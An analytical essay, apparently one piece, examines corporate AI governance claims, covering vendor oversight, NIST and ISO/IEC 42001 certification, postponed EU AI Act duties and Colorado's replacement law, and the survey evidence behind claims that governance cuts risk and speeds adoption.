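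Many buyers can't inspect a vendor's model, which the vendor may treat as a trade secret or rent from a larger AI company. The vendor's written answers to a buyer's questions can still show what it has promised, which documents exist and where it has no answer. They also make vendors easier to compare, and a buyer can hold the vendor to them by writing them into the contract. But they don't prove that the promises are true, that the tool works on the buyer's job applicants, or that next month's version will behave like today's. The quality of the answers may also reflect the size of the vendor's compliance department more than the quality of its product.

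A vendor's refusal to answer is also weaker evidence than FairNow suggests. A start-up that won't say how it tests for bias probably hasn't tested. But a very large vendor may refuse to fill in any small customer's form and send a standard set of documents instead, which is more a sign of its bargaining power than of the model's quality.

A buyer that can't inspect a model can often test its outputs. An employer could try a hiring tool on past applications whose outcomes it knows, or submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Once the tool is in use, the employer can compute impact ratios from its own results. None of these tests requires the vendor's source code, but the contract has to allow them.

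NIST's subcategories also apply after the purchase. Under Govern 6.2, companies should have contingency plans in case high-risk AI from another company fails, and under Manage 3.1 they should regularly monitor the risks that come with it. A questionnaire filed away after signing meets neither. Sethupathy's wider programme does include monitoring, so the gap comes from relying on the questionnaire alone.

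### Testing, monitoring and documentation

Sethupathy wants companies to test AI before and after deployment, more rigorously where the risk is higher. In Measure 2.4, NIST similarly asks organisations to monitor how systems behave in production. NIST and ISO fit together least well on bias. In Measure 2.11, NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it pairs this measure only with ISO guidance on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society, not with the ISO controls on validation or monitoring. A company can include bias in its validation tests, and would be wise to, but an employer that wants to know whether its hiring tool favours men should not assume that following ISO will lead it to calculate an impact ratio.

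Some uses have no obvious figure to calculate. If an assistant summarises interview notes, there is no single correct summary to check against, and a reviewer may think an omission trivial even when it ruins a candidate's chances. NIST's Measure 1.1 asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The company could then have a second person compare a sample of summaries with the notes, and record that this catches only some errors. It may later be able to use a four-stage method for building its own evaluations, which NIST has drafted and opened for comment until October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

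NIST also addresses the worry that a company will judge itself too leniently. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

Documentation collects the results of all the other parts. Sethupathy asks for governance policies, regular compliance and testing reports, and model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. ISO expects much more for each system, including impact assessments, testing plans and a log of problems and repairs. Sethupathy concedes that documentation can be a heavy burden and that companies have to weigh it against practicality.

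If an applicant complained in June about a rejection in March, the employer would need to know which version of the tool was running, what information it received about the applicant, what score it gave and whether anyone reviewed the result. A model card from the launch contains none of this, and if the vendor has since replaced the model, the card may describe software that no longer exists. The change logs and audit trails that Sethupathy wants in the inventory would supply some of the information, and the event logs in ISO's B.6.2.8 could supply the rest. If the employer bought the tool, those logs may be on the vendor's servers, so the employer has to secure access to them when it signs the contract.

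### What certification involves

A company that wants a certificate first buys the standard, compares its own practices with it and fills the gaps. Sethupathy says the whole process can take a year or more. The certifier then proceeds in steps:

1. In a pre-audit, it settles the scope with the company and plans the work.
2. In stage one, it reads the documents and judges whether the management system has the necessary processes on paper.
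3. In stage two, it interviews staff, observes their work and examines records to see whether they follow those processes.
4. If the company passes, it issues a certificate valid for three years.
5. It returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, according to IAS's *Section 9* (2021), a set of slides on the rules for certifiers.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the standards company BSI. The process includes watching a certifier conduct an audit, and the accreditation body repeats its review every year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In July 2025 ISO (2025) published additional requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. An announcement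 of BSI's accreditation, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, raises the prospect of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells accredited certification, but the disputes in New York over who counts as a legitimate auditor suggest that the worry is real.

A certificate may cover only part of what a company does. Sethupathy notes that a company can seek one for only some of its systems, such as those it sells. A certificate that LRQA (2025) issued to ANS Group, a company in Manchester, covers the management system for ANS's role as a user of third-party AI. A customer interested in AI that a certified company builds itself would need to read the scope line to see whether the certificate covers it. The ANS certificate is a single page and does not include the auditors' detailed findings.

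The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether any model is accurate or fair, even for systems within its scope. ISO describes the standard as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU's AI Act, which targets the development and deployment of individual systems.

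In the invented example, the hiring tool's impact ratio for women fell to 0.70. An auditor who found no test records for such a tool should object. But the standard sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep both the tool and the certificate if it had measured and investigated the ratio, concluded that the tool was lawful, and had the responsible manager accept the remaining risk, as clause 6.1.3 allows. The statement of applicability also lets the employer leave out controls if it can justify each omission.

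In response to the charge that a certificate is just another one-off audit, Sethupathy says that surveillance audits keep governance "a priority rather than a one-time initiative". That is true of the programme. Staff who expect an auditor every year have a reason to keep the inventory current and follow up alerts, and a certifier can withdraw the certificate if the company lets its programme lapse.

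The reply is less convincing for individual systems, because an annual visit leaves the same gaps as New York's annual bias audit, and an auditor who reviews only a sample of the records may miss a fault during the visit. The company's own monitoring still has to catch faults between visits. As in New York, the company chooses and pays its auditor, though accreditation provides a check that New York's bias auditors did not have. Sethupathy gives no figures on whether certified companies have fewer AI failures than others, and few may exist because the standard is so new.

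## Whether governance reduces legal risk and speeds up adoption

Sethupathy claims that governance lowers a company's business and regulatory risk and also builds the trust that lets it adopt AI faster. Optro's slides call this "two-sided ROI" (return on investment). A company could demonstrate the lower risk by having fewer fines, lawsuits and failures than similar companies without a governance programme, and the faster adoption by taking less time to turn a proposed use of AI into a working one. Sethupathy offers neither comparison, so the case depends on more indirect evidence.

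### Legal pressure when deadlines move

Optro's slides list 35 laws, rules and standards, seven of them voluntary. An employer that screens applicants with software would care most about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act, New York's Local Law 144 and the state laws in California, Colorado and Illinois. Two of these changed a great deal in mid-2026.

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including stand-alone systems used for hiring, education and credit assessment. The duties for these stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the Council's final approval of the change. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July and is in force. According to Steptoe's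 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose AI models still apply, and most transparency duties kept their start date of August 2026.

Colorado went further and repealed its AI Act before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk AI and to assess its impact every year. The replacement drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Under the new law, as summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a company whose software materially influences decisions about jobs, loans or housing must tell people about it, explain the software's role within 30 days of a bad outcome and keep records for three years. People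 can also ask for a human to review the decision. These duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay them.

Optro advertised its May 2026 webinar by saying that the EU's AI Act was becoming mandatory that year and that organisations faced "a critical turning point". The slides correctly gave the later date for high-risk systems, but still listed the Colorado AI Act on the day the governor signed its repeal.

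A company that built a programme only to meet the EU's August deadline was ready 16 months early, and one that set up yearly impact assessments only for Colorado built something the state no longer requires. A company that cares only about compliance has good reason to wait when deadlines move, and after seeing two move, it may expect another to do the same. But if a programme takes a year to build, a company that needs it by December 2027 should start by the end of 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to use the extra time to settle who is responsible for AI, check suppliers and set up ways to report incidents. Sethupathy recommends similar steps, though law firms also earn money from such preparation.

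The simplest parts of the programme are least affected when laws change. Under Colorado's new law, a company still has to know which of its tools influence decisions about people, so it needs something like an inventory. The law also requires developers to tell their customers about material updates. In the invented hiring example, the employer would have heard about the March update and could have tested the tool at once. The requirement slightly weakens the case for constant monitoring, because fewer changes would go unannounced.

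Sethupathy argues that the other reasons for governance remain even when a deadline is missed. They told SiliconANGLE that a company running dozens or hundreds of AI systems without governing them faces "huge amounts of business risk". Optro points to growing litigation and to the rise in the share of S&P 500 companies that disclose material AI risks in their financial filings, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. These disclosures are weak evidence of danger, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company and because more companies now use AI.

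A €300,000 fine against a bank in Berlin is better evidence. The bank's automated system had rejected a credit application without the transparency that the GDPR requires, according to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*. Existing law was enough for the regulator to impose the fine. Colorado's replacement law likewise leaves people free to sue for discrimination under existing law, and it sets out how to divide fault between a tool's developer and the company using it. Customers can also put pressure on companies. Fidelity Investments, one of IBM's case studies, credits its review process with helping it answer clients' growing demands for information about its AI.

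So the risks are real whatever happens to the deadlines, but it is less clear how far governance reduces them. In another of IBM's cases, a financial firm examined all 165 features in a credit-scoring model used to price loans and removed three that had no causal link to a borrower's ability to repay. That may well have prevented unfair prices and perhaps a lawsuit, but nobody can measure how many lawsuits were avoided. The executives IBM surveyed estimated that AI ethics had improved their regulatory fines and settlement costs by 14% over a year, but they could not compare this with what would have happened without governance.

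### Four premises about adoption

Sethupathy's argument that governance speeds up adoption has four premises:

1. Lack of trust is the main barrier to adopting AI.
2. Good governance builds trust.
3. Governance weighted by risk costs little for low-risk uses.
4. Adding governance after a system is running costs more than starting with it.

They told Reich Pogladic in 2024 that lack of trust was "the number one barrier", and defined it as concern about privacy, security, bias, reliability and regulation. That definition covers nearly every reason to hesitate except cost, a shortage of skills and having no use for AI. Their evidence was that the number of Fortune 500 companies citing AI as a risk had risen by 473.5% in a year, to more than 55% of the list. But a company can cite AI as a risk because it uses AI heavily.

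IBM's survey gives the premise some support, since 56% of the organisations it covered named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as key barriers to adoption. That figure combines four concerns and doesn't show how they rank against cost or skills. In earlier IBM research, 75% of executives called the lack of a comprehensive regulatory framework a key barrier. The two surveys may not be comparable, but the higher figure gives little reason to think distrust is the main barrier. It also suggests that some companies would welcome the laws that legislators have been delaying.

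A better survey would include firms of every size, even those that don't use AI, and offer "we have no use for it" as an answer. National statistical offices are better placed to run one than companies that sell governance products. Without such a survey, these figures support no claim stronger than "a common barrier in large companies."

The link from governance to trust is plausible, and easiest to see inside a company. An employer's lawyers may block a hiring tool because nobody can tell them whether it treats women fairly. If the company already has test results and a named person responsible for the tool, the lawyers may approve it in a week, or they may reject it because of the results. Sethupathy wrote in 2024 that some AI was not yet reliable enough to deploy in employment, finance or healthcare without great care. Good governance should sometimes slow adoption in those fields, because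 the distrust is justified.

A governance programme doesn't guarantee trust either. In IBM's survey, 61% of executives named increased trust as a benefit of investing in AI ethics, yet 53% said their governing bodies for AI ethics were not effective. Both figures are executives' views of their own companies, and executives may be poor judges of whether job applicants or customers feel reassured.

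The premise about low-risk uses holds for each use but not necessarily for all of them together, because Sethupathy's scheme still requires an assessment of every one. Suppose a company spends two hours on each of 1,000 low-risk uses and 60 hours on each of 20 high-risk uses. The high-risk uses take 1,200 hours in total, and the low-risk ones take 2,000, about a year's work for one person. Assessing similar uses as a group, as ISO allows, would save much of that time.

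Even a well-run programme can cause delay. In its account of Fidelity, IBM acknowledges that responsible AI initiatives can hold up projects or limit what AI is used for, and that resistance to them is inevitable. Fidelity limited this resistance by streamlining its process and explaining what the firm stood to lose. The account gives no figures for how long projects waited before or after these changes.

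Sethupathy relies on experience to argue that late governance costs more. They told Reich Pogladic that companies that add governance late often have to switch AI providers or rebuild models. The argument is most convincing for choices that are easy to make at the start and hard to reverse, such as securing access to a vendor's logs in the contract. It is less convincing for elaborate procedures, because many AI pilots never go into regular use and a company that fully documents each one will waste much of the effort. Colorado's repeal also shows that early compliance work can turn out to be unnecessary.

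### Cars and traffic rules

Sethupathy compares AI to the early automobile. In this account, people saw the first cars as an unreliable and risky novelty, and over time speed limits, traffic police, driving licences and better technology increased adoption. One good point in the analogy is that rules can make people more willing to use something dangerous. For example, few people would want to drive in a city where anyone could ignore a red light.

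But Sethupathy credits both rules and better technology, and the analogy doesn't separate their effects. Cars also became far cheaper. And the spread of cars probably led to some of the rules, since towns had little need for traffic police before there was much traffic.

The larger problem with the analogy is that traffic rules bind everyone, while a company's AI programme binds only that company. Drivers benefit from speed limits mostly because other drivers have to obey them. A company with an AI programme is more like a haulage firm that services its lorries and trains its drivers, which is sensible, and customers may prefer such a firm, but it doesn't make the roads safe. The analogy therefore supports public regulation of AI better than it supports voluntary governance by each company. It doesn't justify every regulation, because a speed limit of walking pace would have kept most people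 from buying a car.

### The 34% figure

Optro's business case cites "34% higher op profits" for organisations that invest in AI governance, a figure its slides attribute to IBM in 2025. The likely source is *The AI ethics trust engine*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value published in October 2025. The institute worked with Oxford Economics to survey 915 executives in 18 industries. It sorted their organisations into four groups by the share of AI spending that went to AI ethics, from 5% or less in the lowest group to 10% or more in the highest. Ethics spending included training, tools, staff, consultants and research.

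The highest group reported 34% more operating profit attributable to AI in 2023 than the lowest. The slide leaves out "attributable to AI", so a reader might think the companies' total profit was a third larger. IBM calculated the average percentage change in operating profit that executives credited to AI, and its chart of these changes goes no higher than 9%. If the lowest group had credited AI with a 6% rise in profit, for example, a figure 34% higher would be about 8%, a difference of two percentage points. The gap averaged 30% over two years, so the slide also uses the more flattering figure.

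IBM found only an association. A company that is good at AI may earn more from it and also have more to spend on ethics. IBM writes that ethics spending explains only a "relatively modest portion" of AI's benefits, and that the link most likely reflects how mature an organisation's use of AI is. The profit figures also rely on executives' own judgments of what produced the profit, and an executive who has approved a large ethics budget has a reason to believe it paid off.

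The number has since been used to make a stronger claim. In The AI Summit New York's *The Business Case for AI Governance*, Alex Wylie, a marketing director at IBM, said organisations with strong governance frameworks saw a 34% increase in operating profit from their AI uses. Wylie was describing a newer IBM study of governance, probably the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Go Further, Faster with AI* (2025), and Optro may have taken its figure from that study. Either way, the evidence comes from surveys by a company that sells governance software. Academics from Notre Dame and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte helped write the October report, but IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the work. An independent study would follow similar companies, starting before they adopted a governance programme, and count delayed and cancelled projects as well as profits.

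### Adoption that outruns control

Distrust does not appear to be keeping many companies from adopting AI. Sethupathy's own employer, Optro, surveyed 822 people who make decisions about compliance and technology, and concluded that AI adoption was scaling while controls were not. An earlier survey, AuditBoard's *From blueprint to reality*, covered 412 people in June 2025. It found that 82% reported moderate to extensive use of AI, but only 25% had a fully implemented governance programme. More than 80% said their organisations were very or extremely concerned about AI's risks, so most were using AI despite their concern.

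Other surveys had similar results. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track it. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation project that found 87% of companies had not publicly committed to any named governance framework. A company can govern its AI well without announcing a framework, but few felt they needed to announce one before using AI. WRKdefined's advertisement for a podcast with Sethupathy contains the same contradiction, saying that AI adoption in human resources stalls without governance and, a few lines later, that AI there is expanding rapidly.

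The best reply is that these are different kinds of adoption. An employee can start drafting emails with a chatbot in a minute, often without asking anyone. A bank that wants to use software to refuse loans has to satisfy its lawyers, its risk managers and perhaps a regulator. The first kind could spread quickly while distrust holds up the second. Sethupathy's wording allows for this distinction, since they speak of companies innovating "in areas they might have previously avoided". IBM similarly observes that teams often avoid riskier uses, such as AI agents for financial reporting, because they lack clear guidance.

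This supports a much narrower version of the argument. For everyday uses, governance mostly adds steps. A recruiter who could have opened a chatbot immediately has to wait for approval, and the company accepts the delay in return for fewer leaks of applicants' data. For high-stakes uses, governance may shorten the wait because the company has already answered the lawyers' questions. A company may therefore get lower risk mainly from everyday uses and faster adoption from high-stakes ones. The surveys can't confirm this, because their published results don't separate low-stakes from high-stakes uses.

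### From governance to governance software

Sethupathy also argues that companies need specialised software for AI governance. Sethupathy told Reich Pogladic that governing by hand is slow, and that using a "hodgepodge of existing tools" creates extra work and causes companies to miss things.

The AuditBoard survey fits this argument poorly. Asked about the main barriers to governing AI, 44% of respondents named unclear ownership, 39% a lack of expertise and 34% limited resources. Fewer than 15% said the main problem was a lack of tools. Many also lacked basic controls, with only 28% logging how people used AI, 25% documenting their models and 23% controlling access to AI systems. AuditBoard sensibly recommended setting up inventories, approvals and documentation before automating, warning that automation may otherwise "simply replicate gaps at scale".

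AuditBoard acknowledges the sample's limits. The respondents all came from an online panel, had a say in buying compliance software, and worked at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Nobody knows how well they represent other firms. But people who help buy such software should notice sooner than most when they lack it, so their answer is still some evidence.

Governance software is more useful to companies that use a lot of AI. IBM reports that organisations with control built into their systems run 16 times as many AI agents as those that govern by hand, and have operating margins 18% higher. Automated governance may have allowed these companies to run more agents, but it is just as likely that they automated because they already had too many agents to govern by hand.

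A firm with 60 employees and ten AI tools could do most of what Sethupathy recommends with what it already has:

| Task | What a small firm can use | When special software becomes useful |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A shared spreadsheet with an owner for each use | Hundreds of systems, or entries that change every week |
| Risk tiers | One more column and a page of rules | Many departments that rate the same use differently |
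| Vendor oversight | A questionnaire and a few contract terms | Dozens of vendors with different renewal dates |
| Bias tests | Selection rates calculated in a spreadsheet | Many tools, or tests too frequent to run by hand |
| Reviews | Calendar reminders | Several people who must approve in a set order |
| Watching AI agents | Built-in logs, and human approval for important actions | Agents that act faster than anyone can check |

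Calculating the impact ratio in the invented hiring example takes three divisions, and software would not have decided for the employer what to do about the result of 0.70. The firm would need somebody with the time to do the calculation and the authority to stop using the tool. The last row of the table is different because a monthly spreadsheet check will come too late if an agent can send a thousand messages in an hour. The firm then has to either buy automatic controls or limit what the agent may do. Limiting the agent will often be cheaper for a small firm.
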